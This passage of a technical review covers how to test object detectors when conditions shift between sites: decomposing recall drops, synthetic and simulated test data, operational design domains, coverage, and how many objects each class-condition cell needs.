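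Training with swapped backgrounds helped modestly on images with new backgrounds. The model trained this way kept 39% of its AP on those images, compared with 35% for the version trained without altered images. Training with rotated objects helped much more against rotation, raising the share of AP kept from 59% to 82%.

In Zlotnikov and colleagues' tests, training with swapped backgrounds improved performance on the four other types of alteration by only about 0.7 points. They report a gain of 11.3 points because their average for the detector without this training includes swapped backgrounds, on which every version does badly, while their average for the retrained detector leaves them out.

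Training on real images from many places may help more. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested wildlife models on 31,131 images from sites in Kenya, Namibia and Malawi that had contributed no training data. Two YOLO detectors, trained on a regional dataset to find and name animals, detected no animal in about a quarter of the images. YOLOv10x, for example, detected nothing in 847 images of spotted hyenas and 624 of warthogs. MegaDetector, which finds animals but doesn't name them, missed them in 1.6% of the images.

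MegaDetector's architecture or its training on millions of images from many projects could explain its advantage equally well. Fergus presents the comparison as a test of architecture, because the model that classified MegaDetector's detections was trained on the same regional data as the YOLO detectors. Fergus also gives no miss rates for the YOLO detectors at their training sites, so it is unclear how many of their misses were caused by the move to new sites.

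According to Alsini, fine-tuning a broadly trained model with a few hundred local images usually restores most of the lost performance. But this can make the model dependent on the new background, and Alsini notes that models for fixed sites lose accuracy over time as the vegetation behind the animals changes.

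## Separating the causes when several conditions change at once

A new site usually changes several conditions at once. When a pedestrian detector is moved from a suburb to a station district, there may be more people after dark, denser crowds, a different camera and annotators who follow different rules. If recall falls, developers can't tell from the drop alone whether to collect night images, replace the camera or correct the labels. Published tests often don't separate the causes either. For example, Mahin and colleagues state that their design isolates the effect of weather, but the country changed too.

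### Splitting a fall in recall

A class's recall at a site is the average of its recall in each condition, weighted by how often the class occurs there:

recall = sum over conditions of (share of the class's objects in the condition × recall in the condition)

This holds exactly whenever each object falls into one and only one condition. It does not hold for AP, because AP ranks detections from all conditions together. The table gives an invented example for pedestrians.

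| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pedestrians by day | 90% | 40% |
| Share of pedestrians at night | 10% | 60% |
| Recall by day | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Recall at night | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Overall recall | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Overall recall falls by 0.21. If site A had site B's share of night-time pedestrians but kept its own recall by day and at night, its overall recall would be 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.50, or 0.62. The larger share of night-time pedestrians therefore accounts for 0.15 of the fall, and worse detection within each condition accounts for the other 0.06. Most of the fall comes from the detector's low recall at night, which was already present at site A but had little effect on overall recall because few pedestrians there appeared at night.

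The split depends on the order of comparison. If recall within each condition changes first, overall recall drops from 0.77 to 0.735, so worse detection accounts for only 0.035 of the total drop and the larger share of night data for 0.175. The two orders give different results because darkness reduces recall more at site B (by 0.35) than at site A (by 0.30).

Demographers face the same problem when they compare death rates in populations with different mixes of ages. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes Evelyn Kitagawa's 1955 solution, which averages the two groups' values. In the example, it attributes about 0.16 to more night and 0.05 to worse detection. Kitagawa's other version separates out the part that depends on both changes, which gives 0.15 for more night, 0.035 for worse detection and 0.025 for the two together. No version is the only correct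 one, but they all attribute most of this fall to more night.

When more than two conditions change, *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each change's effect over every order in which the changes could be introduced. Five changes, such as objects, light, crowding, camera and labelling rules, can be ordered in 120 ways, and the method requires an estimate of recall for each of their 32 combinations. It also requires knowing which factors influence which. For example, if bars at site B draw crowds after dark, someone has to decide whether to attribute the recall lost in those crowds to night or to crowding.

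*ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) handles linked factors by using conditional shares. In the pedestrian example, these would be the share of pedestrians out at night and the share of those night-time pedestrians who are in crowds. The method explains changes in a model's average prediction, not in its errors, and the researchers tested it on tabular data such as census records.

Recall can't be compared between sites for a condition that occurs at only one of them, such as snow. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) therefore compares performance on a shared mix that gives the most weight to conditions common at both sites. It separately counts losses on conditions that are rare or absent in the original data. In the day and night example, this weighting attributes 0.17 to the change in mix and 0.04 to worse detection.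 The paper tests the method on census data and satellite image classification, but not on object detection.

Small samples can make any of these splits uncertain. Suppose site A's figures come from 1,000 labelled pedestrians, only 100 of them at night. The true night recall could plausibly be from 0.40 to 0.60. Even if site B's figures were exact, the part due to a higher share of night-time pedestrians could be from 0.10 to 0.20, and the part due to worse detection could be from 0 to 0.12.

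The cause of the second part is also unidentified. Site B's nights may be darker, its camera may be blurrier, or its pedestrians may block one another from view more often. Dividing night into lit and unlit streets could show that some of the loss attributed to worse detection comes from a different mix of those streets.

### Different labels or different images

Developers can isolate the effect of a change in labelling rules without collecting new images by scoring the same detections against different labels. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) did a limited version of this for class names in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*. They trained a separate Faster R-CNN detector on each of four datasets, two of varied everyday photographs (COCO and Objects365) and two of street scenes (Cityscapes and BDD100K), and tested each detector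 on all four.

One study first scored only classes with the same name in both datasets. It then used CLIP to replace each predicted class name with the most similar name in the test dataset, if the two were similar enough, and left the boxes unchanged. Any gain from this renaming suggests how much of the loss came from the datasets naming classes differently.

The paper is inconsistent about which datasets were used for training and which for testing. Its table headings label the columns as training data, but several passages describe them as test data. The headings are probably right, since they agree with the abstract and imply that each dataset's own detector performs best on it. If the columns were test data, a detector trained on Cityscapes would beat the Objects365 detector on Objects365 images, which is implausible. The table below follows the headings and gives mAP on a scale of 0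 to 1.

| Trained on | Tested on | Exact names | Names aligned | Detector trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Cityscapes | 0.206 | 0.235 | 0.402 |
| Objects365 | Cityscapes | 0.268 | 0.296 | 0.402 |
| BDD100K | Cityscapes | 0.275 | 0.287 | 0.402 |
| Cityscapes | BDD100K | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.298 |
| Cityscapes | COCO | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.376 |
| BDD100K | COCO | 0.019 | 0.038 | 0.376 |
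| Objects365 | COCO | 0.286 | 0.322 | 0.376 |

Detectors trained on street scenes nearly failed on COCO, while the COCO detector reached about half of the Cityscapes detector's mAP on Cityscapes. Aligning the class names added 0.012 to 0.036 mAP across all pairs of datasets. This closed about 15% of the gap from COCO to Cityscapes, 4% from Cityscapes to COCO, and 40% from Objects365 to COCO. Different class names therefore explain little of the loss in most pairs.

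Besides visual differences, the rest of the loss includes differences in how tightly annotators draw boxes and whether they label distant people, which renaming cannot correct. COCO also has far more training images than Cityscapes. The exact gains are uncertain because another table in the paper gives the gain from Objects365 to Cityscapes as 0.15 instead of 0.028. The paper has no results by class.

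Chakraborty and colleagues also examined boxes that were well placed but had the wrong class name. They counted an error as a near miss if the correct class was among the five classes in the test dataset closest in meaning to the predicted one. Near misses made up 33% of these errors when models were trained on Objects365 and tested on Cityscapes, compared with 4% when they were trained on Cityscapes and tested on COCO. But the criterion is much easier to meet with the 8 classes of Cityscapes than with COCO's 80.

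For a more complete check, the new site's annotators could relabel a sample of the old site's images. Rescoring the old detections against the new labels would show the effect of the labelling rules, including those about boxes and distant objects.

### Changing one factor and holding the rest

For the other causes, developers can deliberately change one factor, as the *ContextShift* experiment did with backgrounds. To isolate the camera's effect, they could mount both sites' cameras side by side on one vehicle. To hold the place fixed, they can drive through it repeatedly. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) describes a dataset, CATS-V2V, with ten drives at each of ten locations in varying weather and light. But traffic still differs between drives, so researchers who want identical objects usually alter existing images or simulate new ones.

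Such tests are useful only if they predict real results. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes a common measure, the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which compares the results of several systems in simulation with their results in reality. A value near 1 means that systems that do better in simulation also do better in reality. The coefficient does not measure the size of the errors. If three detectors miss 2%, 4% and 6% of pedestrians in simulation and 20%, 30% and 40% on the street, the coefficient is still 1.

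### Artificial noise, snow and fog

The easiest method is to apply a filter to existing photographs. The objects, their positions and their labels stay the same, so any change in recall comes from the filter. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) checked how well such tests predict performance in real bad weather. They used segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, trained on Cityscapes. They applied 15 kinds of synthetic corruption to Cityscapes images and compared each model's accuracy on the corrupted images with its accuracy on ACDC's real images of adverse conditions.

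| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | all ACDC conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificially corrupted images are a reliable stand-in for real conditions when comparing models. The average correlation supports this for overall rankings, but the results for fog and night do not. Artificial frost, which lays a picture of ice over the image, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. This suggests that the correlations partly reflect how good each model is in general. The brightness filter predicted performance at night poorly, as expected, because it makes images brighter. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) found the same pattern for snow, fog and brightness in a larger benchmark. Both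 comparisons average over classes, so neither shows whether a filter predicts which class's performance will drop most.

Simulating fog more realistically requires knowing the distance to what each pixel shows. Taylor and colleagues describe a foggy version of Cityscapes made with the Koschmieder model, the standard formula for contrast loss given earlier. Its fog has the same density everywhere, whereas real fog drifts in patches and glows around headlights. Errors in the distance estimates can also make an object too clear or too faint. The results are hard to check because real test sets are small. Foggy Driving, for example, has 101 images.

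### Relit and generated images

Darkening a daytime photograph leaves out the light that street lamps and other sources would add at night. *NPSim* (2025) describes a method that reconstructs the shapes and surfaces in daytime ACDC images, then uses ray tracing to compute how lamps would light them. The work includes labels for windows, street lights, advertisements and other light sources in 230 real night images, which are used to learn which objects shine at night. The method still has to guess which lamps are on. It keeps the buildings and road users where they were, which helps to isolate the effect of light, but daytime traffic is a poor guide to a real night.

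*InvRGB+L* (2025) combines camera and laser data to relight scenes with adjustable street lamps and headlights. The paper fine-tunes an existing detector on 100 generated night images containing 121 labelled cars, then tests it on 50 real night images. This shows whether relit images are useful for training, but not whether a detector makes the same errors on them as it does at night. The test covers only cars, so it provides no evidence about pedestrians.

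Image generators can make broader changes from a text instruction, such as turning a clear street into a snowy one. Unlike a filter, a generator may also remove, add or reshape objects. If it erases 5% of the pedestrians but the labels stay the same, a detector that finds 80% of the remaining pedestrians will have a measured recall of only 76%. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) reports that "hallucinated" images had to be filtered out before training. When tested on real images, Faster R-CNN benefited most from the generated training images, and YOLO models benefited less.

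Even a generated image that looks faithful may not test what it is supposed to. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) examined whether models rely on the same parts of a real image and its generated counterpart. For each image, they searched for a small pixel change that would shift the model's output by a set amount, and mapped where that change lay. They did this for ten image generators and three models, which predicted the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines.

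Similarity between the images, or between the model's outputs, poorly predicted similarity between these maps. For example, a steering model might give the right angle in both images but rely on lane edges in the real one and on a flaw in the sky in the generated one. Darkening the generated road might then barely change the steering error, although darkening the real road would change it. The maps are noisy approximations, and none of the three models detects objects by class, but the result is still a good reason not to accept a generated test set on appearance alone. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) likewise treats image similarity and a detector's response as separate questions.

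### Simulated scenes

A simulator gives the most control, because developers can place the same pedestrian on the same street and change only the hour, the fog or the crowd, but it contains only what somebody has modelled. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) describes two resulting errors: an overly easy simulation hides real failures, and an unrealistic one produces failures that never occur on the road. The paper reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, 76% of which tried to reduce it. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measure, such as perception accuracy together with driving behaviour or safety outcomes.

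How realistic a simulator must be depends on what it is used to test. Practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, noted that a simulator good enough for testing route planning may be unsuitable for testing perception.

*A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) describes a factory detector for vacuum pump parts, trained only on synthetic images. Its recall was 98.5% on other synthetic images but 75.5% on real ones, so its miss rate rose from 1.5% to 24.5%. Precision fell only from 99.5% to 97.4%. The paper suggests that reflections from the metal parts, which are hard to simulate, caused many of the misses. The real images had no labelled boxes, so the real-image scores don't measure whether the detector placed its boxes correctly, and the true gap between synthetic and real performance may be larger.

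Simulators can also misrepresent each class differently. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) compared a digital twin (a virtual copy of real roads) with real scans from roadside lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Cars in the twin were 15% shorter than real ones and had half as many laser points, and trucks were 2.6 metres shorter. The twin also lacked street clutter. When a detector trained in the twin was run on real validation scans, two thirds of its confident pedestrian boxes were on clutter. A test inside the twin could not have revealed those false alarms. Correcting the length of the predicted trucks alone raised truck AP by 0.076. Comparing sizes and point counts class by class is therefore an easy way to find faults in a simulator before trusting its results.

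### When conditions make each other worse

Even a perfectly realistic test of one factor can miss a failure that requires two. Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.90 on an empty street by day. A crowd that partly hides the pedestrian lowers the score by 0.20, darkness lowers it by 0.25, and the two effects simply add when both are present. With a confidence threshold of 0.50, the detector still reports the pedestrian in a daytime crowd (0.70) or on an empty street at night (0.65), but not in a crowd at night (0.45).

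Over many pedestrians, recall might look like this:

| | Few people | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Night | 0.70 | 0.35 |

Compared with a quiet daytime street, where recall is 0.85, one test would show that crowding lowers recall by 0.05 and another that darkness lowers it by 0.15. Adding the two losses gives a predicted recall of 0.65 in a crowd at night, but the actual recall is 0.35.

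Overall recall therefore depends on how often the conditions occur together, as well as on how common each one is. Suppose two sites each have half of their pedestrians at night and half in crowds. At the first site, all the crowds gather by day, so overall recall is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.70, or 0.75. At the second, they all gather at night, so it is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.35, or 0.60.

Measuring this effect requires a test set with both crowded and quiet streets, each by day and at night. Real datasets often lack one of these four combinations. The benchmark for night and rain described earlier, for example, has no rainy images in full daylight, so it can't show whether rain does more harm in the dark.

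Altered images can fill such gaps. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* describes a test that keeps the labelled scenes fixed, varies weather and light together, and maps the combinations in which each detector reaches a required F1. The test also applies one detector's map to another and counts how often this would reverse the decision about whether the second detector reaches that F1. Such a map can show interactions that separate tests of weather and light would miss, but its realism is limited by that of the altered images.

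### Reproducing several changes on labelled data

Another approach is to recreate all the changes observed in use on old data whose correct answers are known. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) does this for changes in the population, such as customers becoming less active, and for faults in the data pipeline, such as a failed link between two tables that records active customers as inactive. Both can produce the same figures in the model's input.

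Leest and colleagues recreate a population change by giving more weight to old records that resemble the current ones. They recreate a fault by damaging the old records in the same way the fault does. They then run the model on the adjusted records and score its outputs against the known answers.

Assuming the wrong cause can be worse than assuming no change. In a test with a model that predicts which customers of a music service will leave, reweighting alone estimated F1 with an average error of 0.01 when only behaviour had changed. When a link between tables had failed instead, its average error was 0.16, while assuming that F1 had not changed gave an error of 0.09.

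Recreating both the population change and the fault usually worked best. On 12 datasets with missing values, the average error in F1 was 2.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 3.8 when recreating only the population change, 4.0 with only the fault and 4.8 with neither. Exceptions included loan defaults with missing values, where assuming no change in F1 gave the smallest error.

The experiments also produced an interaction of the kind described above. In one week of the customer example, correcting a currency error would have improved the model more than any other repair. A test that recreated the faults but not the change in customers predicted that the same repair would make the model slightly worse.

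All of these experiments used tabular data with simulated faults, and in most of them the researchers assumed they had identified every fault correctly. A camera version could give more weight to old night-time images and add dirty-lens blur to them. But blur, glare and crowding are much harder to measure and recreate than a missing table entry, and the method cannot recreate a change that nobody has identified. Even in the customer example, it missed a sharp one-week drop in performance, and the cause remained unknown.

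## Testing each class under each expected condition

A test can reveal that a detector misses pedestrians in night-time crowds only if the test images include such crowds. Developers therefore need to list the expected conditions before they collect test data. Standards for automated driving call these conditions, in which a system is designed to work, the operational design domain (ODD). Developers can turn the list into a table with one cell for each class under each combination of conditions, then record the number of test objects in each cell and the share that the detector misses.

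### Writing down the operating conditions

The main international standard for such lists is ISO 34503 (International Organization for Standardization, 2023), which was written for self-driving vehicles. It draws on the British specification PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020). Both sort conditions into the same three categories.

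| Category | Examples from PAS 1883:2020 | Possible effect on a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | road type, junctions, buildings, street lights, vegetation | familiar or unfamiliar backgrounds |
| Environmental conditions | rain, snow, fog, smoke, daylight, artificial light | noise, glare, low contrast |
| Dynamic elements | type and density of road users, traffic flow, the vehicle's own speed | class mix, crowding, motion blur |

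The 2020 specification gives numerical limits for several conditions. Day means more than 2,000 lux, night means less than 1 lux, and anything in between counts as low light. Heavy rain starts at 7.6 millimetres per hour, and heavy snow means visibility below 500 metres. These definitions can differ from the labels in image datasets. A street with working lamps usually has several lux, so it counts as low light, although a dataset would probably label it as night.

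Density has no such scale, so developers have to define "crowded" themselves, for example by the number of overlapping pairs per image. The list of road users is also coarse. It requires vulnerable road users and animals to be considered but does not separate, for instance, cyclists from wheelchair users. *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, has since replaced the specification with a guide to applying ISO 34503. The guide's scope includes extra attributes for vehicle types and vulnerable road users.

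Vague entries can commit a developer to more than intended. Under the 2020 rules, a developer who declares a broad attribute must comply with everything below it, so "rainfall" without a limit includes cloudbursts of over 100 millimetres per hour. Khastgir also warns that a checklist can miss dependencies between conditions, such as a rule that a vehicle may use motorways only in dry weather. Written rules can express these dependencies, and software can check them. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) presents the ISO categories as a template that rejects out-of-range values and requires an entry wherever no safe default exists.

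The ISO standard distinguishes the conditions a system is designed for from the conditions where it will be used, some of which may fall outside the design. It requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the declared design conditions and recommends some tests outside them. It does not cover test procedures, so it does not specify how many pedestrians to include in tests on foggy nights.

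### Deriving the conditions from recorded data

Experts may not know which conditions occur together at a site. Christensen, Köster and colleagues proposed deriving the boundary of the operating conditions from recordings instead, in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (January 2026). Each record is a point whose coordinates are measurements, such as light level and rainfall. The tightest convex outline around all the points would include conditions that nobody recorded. For example, if the records covered only heavy rain at noon and dry nights, the outline would also include moderate rain at dusk.

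Their method surrounds each recorded point with a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition *x*, it combines the values α₁(*x*), α₂(*x*) and so on from all the points:

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × …

If two nearby records give 0.6 and 0.5 and the others give almost nothing, the result is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. The condition counts as one of the operating conditions if this value reaches a threshold. Developers set the threshold using held-out records and the share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. If the data also include conditions known to be out of bounds, the method narrows the nearby functions until those conditions fall clearly outside.

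The method merges nearly identical records before drawing the boundary, so ten thousand similar records of a dry noon count the same as one. The result therefore shows which conditions occur, but not how often. It also leaves out conditions missing from the recordings. If a shuttle has collected data only in summer, its derived conditions would not include snow, even if it will run all winter.

### Representative and complete test sets

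A test set is representative if its conditions and classes occur in the same proportions as at the site, and complete if it includes every relevant combination of class and condition. One test set can rarely meet both criteria well, because some relevant combinations are rare.

Suppose 2% of a site's pedestrians appear in crowds on rainy nights. A representative test set of 1,000 pedestrians would contain about 20 of them, and it would take a set of about 15,000 to include 300. A set designed to cover every combination of conditions could include 300 pedestrians for each of 12 combinations with 3,600 in total, but its overall recall would not estimate the site's. For example, Site A in the previous section had an overall recall of 0.77, with 0.80 by day and 0.50 at night. A test set with equal numbers of pedestrians by day and at night would give 0.65.

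Developers can resolve this by measuring recall in each cell of a complete set and weighting the results by the site's proportions, which they can estimate from a smaller representative sample. For site A, where 90% of pedestrians appear by day, this again gives a recall of 0.77.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects test data for machine learning to have both properties, covering all the operating conditions (completeness) and following their intended distribution (representativeness). *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, August 2026) proposes checking representativeness first and completeness second. It demonstrates the first check on neural networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. These networks receive numbers such as relative altitude, not images.

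For each input, the developers choose a target distribution, preferably from real operations and otherwise from simulation, physical assumptions or expert judgement. They divide the input's range into bins, require at least one data point in every bin, and measure how far the data differ from the target. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all bins of *P* × ln(*P*/*Q*), where *P* is the target share and *Q* the observed share. If the target is half day and half night but 90% of the images show day and 10% show night, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. Stefani and colleagues treat 0.50 or more as a failure, but they set this limit themselves and it does not come from EASA.

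They also tried the chi-squared test, a standard check of whether data fit a distribution, but found it useless at this scale. With 1.97 million rows, it rejected even an input that matched its target almost perfectly, because in a sample that large even tiny deviations are statistically significant.

Data can cover most of the bins and still match the target distribution poorly, as the results for relative altitude show. The data reached 89.65% of the altitude bins, but the divergence was 1.04 because most of the data lay within 500 feet of the other aircraft's altitude, while the target extended to 2,800 feet. By a second measure, Cramér's V, the same match was "good", partly because that measure is less sensitive to empty bins. The target was also only an assumption, and real encounters may well cluster near the same altitude, in which case the data could be more realistic than the target.

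For a perception model, the main weakness of this check is that it examines one input at a time, such as light or crowd density. The previous section described two sites that differ only in whether their crowds gather by day or at night. A test set from the site with daytime crowds would match the other site on light and on crowd density but contain no crowds at night.

Stefani and colleagues check the distribution first because adding data to correct it changes which combinations occur. However, adding data to fill in missing combinations also changes the distribution. One extra image per combination hardly affects the distribution of a large dataset, but hundreds per combination would, so a single test set may never pass both checks, even if they are repeated.

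### Counting covered combinations

The second check comes from a companion paper, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, April 2026). The check divides each input into bins, removes combinations that are impossible or harmless, and lists those that remain untested. In the collision-avoidance example, 100 bins for altitude, 32 for the aircraft's own vertical speed and 60 for the time until closest approach give 192,000 combinations.

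Some of these combinations cannot lead to a collision. For example, an aircraft that can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute cannot close a gap of 1,500 feet in ten seconds. Stefani and colleagues also removed cases in which the two aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 relevant combinations. The existing simulations, which nobody had designed for coverage, contained nearly two million rows of data but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.6%.

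The second exclusion is riskier than the first because aircraft that are moving apart are safe only if neither turns back, and a faulty network could advise a pilot to turn back. Leaving empty streets out of a perception test as harmless could be a similar mistake, because false alarms there can cause needless braking.

Situation coverage applies the same idea to the situations a system may face, and measures the share of them that a test includes. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) uses it to list the ways a car's camera can deteriorate. Six factors related to vehicle use, such as a scratched lens or a misplaced sensor, gave 108 feasible combinations. Each combination becomes part of a testable requirement, for example that the detector must correctly locate pedestrians at a crossing 50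 metres ahead under those conditions.

The proposal has not been tried in an experiment. Shahbeigi and colleagues combine factors only within each of five groups, so their grids have 252 rows in total. Lens scratches and low light are in different groups, so no row combines them, although headlights shining on a scratched lens at night are an obvious danger. Combining factors across all five groups would include such cases but produce about 80 million rows.

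Combination coverage is a compromise. A test set has *t*-way coverage if, for any *t* factors, it includes every possible combination of their values. With *t* = 2, every possible pair of values from two different factors must occur. According to the August paper, EASA's guidance anticipates this pairwise coverage for operating conditions. The invented example below has two light levels, three kinds of weather and two densities, which makes 12 situations. A cross marks each situation in the test set.

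| | Day, sparse | Day, crowded | Night, sparse | Night, crowded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dry** | × | | | × |
| **Rain** | | × | × | |
| **Fog** | × | | | × |

These six situations contain all 16 pairs: six of light and weather, four of light and density, and six of weather and density. The set therefore has full pairwise coverage but only 50% situation coverage. As the number of factors grows, the share of situations needed to cover every pair shrinks quickly. Ten factors with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but fewer than 20 well-chosen situations include every pair.

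Pairwise testing would include the night-time crowds from the previous section, since that failure needed only two conditions. It could miss a failure that occurs only in crowds on rainy nights, a combination the table leaves blank. It also suits ordinary software better than detectors. A software fault usually appears whenever its trigger is present, so one test per pair may be enough, but a detector that misses 20% of pedestrians in a given situation will still find most of them, so one test may not reveal the problem.

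### Why a covered cell can still fail

In the April paper, a combination counts as covered once a single data point falls into it. Stefani and colleagues stress that this shows only that the combination was tested, not that the model behaved correctly there. A test could therefore reach 100% coverage even if the detector fails in half of the combinations.

The driving study by Mahin and colleagues, which tested detectors in fog, rain, snow and darkness, is a real example. Its test set contains these numbers of objects:

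| Class | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2,134 | 7,197 | 2,371 | 2,000 |
| Person | 238 | 1,826 | 778 | 829 |
| Truck | 401 | 553 | 173 | 22 |
| Bus | 23 | 200 | 68 | 57 |

All 16 cells contain objects, so coverage is complete under the single-point rule. Yet the medium-sized YOLOv8 detector found only 7 of the 57 buses at night. Object counts also vary widely, with at least 300 in nine cells but fewer than 300 in every bus cell.

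Cases within a cell can also differ. The test data for "bus, night, dry" may contain only city buses under street lamps, so a good result there is weak evidence of good performance on coaches on unlit roads. Finer cells reduce this problem but need more data, and no table can cover a condition that nobody thought to include.

### How many objects a cell needs

Suppose a detector misses a share *p* of the objects in a cell. If the misses are independent, the probability that it finds all *n* objects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%, since a higher miss rate would make a perfect result even less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

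A cell with 30 objects and no misses therefore supports a limit of about 10%, and a limit of 1% takes about 300 objects. Three classes in the 12 situations above make 36 cells, which need about 10,800 objects at the 1% limit. Rare cells account for most of the data collection. If foggy nights contain one bus per 1,000 images, finding 300 buses takes about 300,000 foggy-night images.

These numbers are a minimum, and they are enough only if the detector misses nothing. One miss among 300 objects raises the upper limit to 1.6%. Even a detector that misses only one object in a thousand would miss about 11 of the 10,800 objects, so it would almost certainly fail in at least one cell. Allowing up to three misses per cell while keeping the 1% limit takes about 775 objects per cell, or 27,900 in total. The same detector would then pass in all 36 cells about three times out of four.

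Detectors for street scenes usually miss far more than 1% of a class when the test includes small and distant objects. In the study by Mahin and colleagues, every detector missed at least 19% of cars even on clear days. A 1% limit is more realistic for objects that are close enough to matter, such as pedestrians within braking distance. When the miss rate is higher, the sample size determines how precisely developers can estimate it. If a detector misses 60 of 300 objects, the 95% interval for its miss rate is about 16% to 25%.

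### What 22 trucks and 23 buses can show

Three of the five detectors in the study by Mahin and colleagues each found 5 of the 22 trucks at night, a recall of 23%. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 43%. One of the three, the medium-sized YOLOv8 detector, had a truck recall of 58% on clear days. The drop is therefore probably real, but the detector may have lost anywhere from a quarter to four fifths of its recall.

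The sample is also too small to rank the detectors. Faster R-CNN found 9 of the same 22 trucks. In the most favourable case for Faster R-CNN, these included the five that the other detectors found, so the results differ on only four trucks. If two detectors were equally good, the same one would find all four by chance in one case out of eight.

The smallest YOLO detector found 17 of the 23 buses in fog, a higher share than of the American buses in clear weather, probably because the buses in fog were easier to detect. Measuring the effect of fog requires knowing how many of these same 23 buses the detector would have found without it. If it would have found 85%, fog reduced its recall by about an eighth, and the 95% interval for its recall in fog, 54% to 87%, allows for a loss of more than a third. The result therefore cannot show that fog is harmless. More buses would narrow the interval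 but would not make the comparison with clear weather fair.

### When objects are not independent

The formulas above treat each object as independent evidence. Test images often come from video, where the same truck may appear in dozens of frames. If the detector misses it in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formulas give.

A common way to approximate the number of independent objects is to divide the number of labelled objects by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of times each object appears and ρ is the correlation between results for the same object. Suppose a cell's 300 labelled pedestrians are 30 people who each appear in ten frames, with a correlation of 0.5. The divisor is 5.5, so the cell is equivalent to about 55 independent pedestrians. With no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is then about 5.5%, compared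 with 1% for 300 independent pedestrians.

Different people on the same drive are not fully independent samples either, because they share the same fog, streets and dirty lens, so three hundred pedestrians from one foggy morning are mainly evidence about that morning. Developers can estimate the uncertainty in recall by repeatedly drawing whole drives at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculating recall each time. This works poorly with only two or three drives, so it is better to collect a few objects on each of many drives than many objects on a few drives.

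Medical datasets have the same structure, because one patient may have several scans. In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes*, Liang, Fan and colleagues (2026) kept each patient's scans together when they split the data into training and validation sets. Only 13 of the 468 kidney lesions in their validation set were solid, the type that includes tumours. Even a model that found all 13 could have a true miss rate of up to 21%, or higher if some of the lesions came from the same patient.

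### Comparing many cells

The more cells developers examine, the more likely they are to find one that looks bad by chance. Suppose all 36 cells have the same true miss rate, and developers flag any cell whose measured miss rate is so high that chance would produce one at least that high in only 5% of samples. They will flag 1.8 cells on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%.

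Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of cells lowers the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5%, but detecting a real failure in any one cell then takes much stronger evidence. In a safety test, keeping the undivided threshold and retesting the flagged cells on new images is usually better, because a real weakness will probably appear again and most chance results will not.

Wrongly passing a bad cell is more dangerous. If developers deploy a detector only when every cell passes, they don't need to correct for the number of cells. A cell whose true miss rate is above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, so a detector with any such cell has at most a 5% chance of being deployed. But if developers approve cells one by one, the expected number of wrong approvals grows with the number of bad cells. Among 20 cells with true miss rates just above the limit, about one would pass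 by chance.

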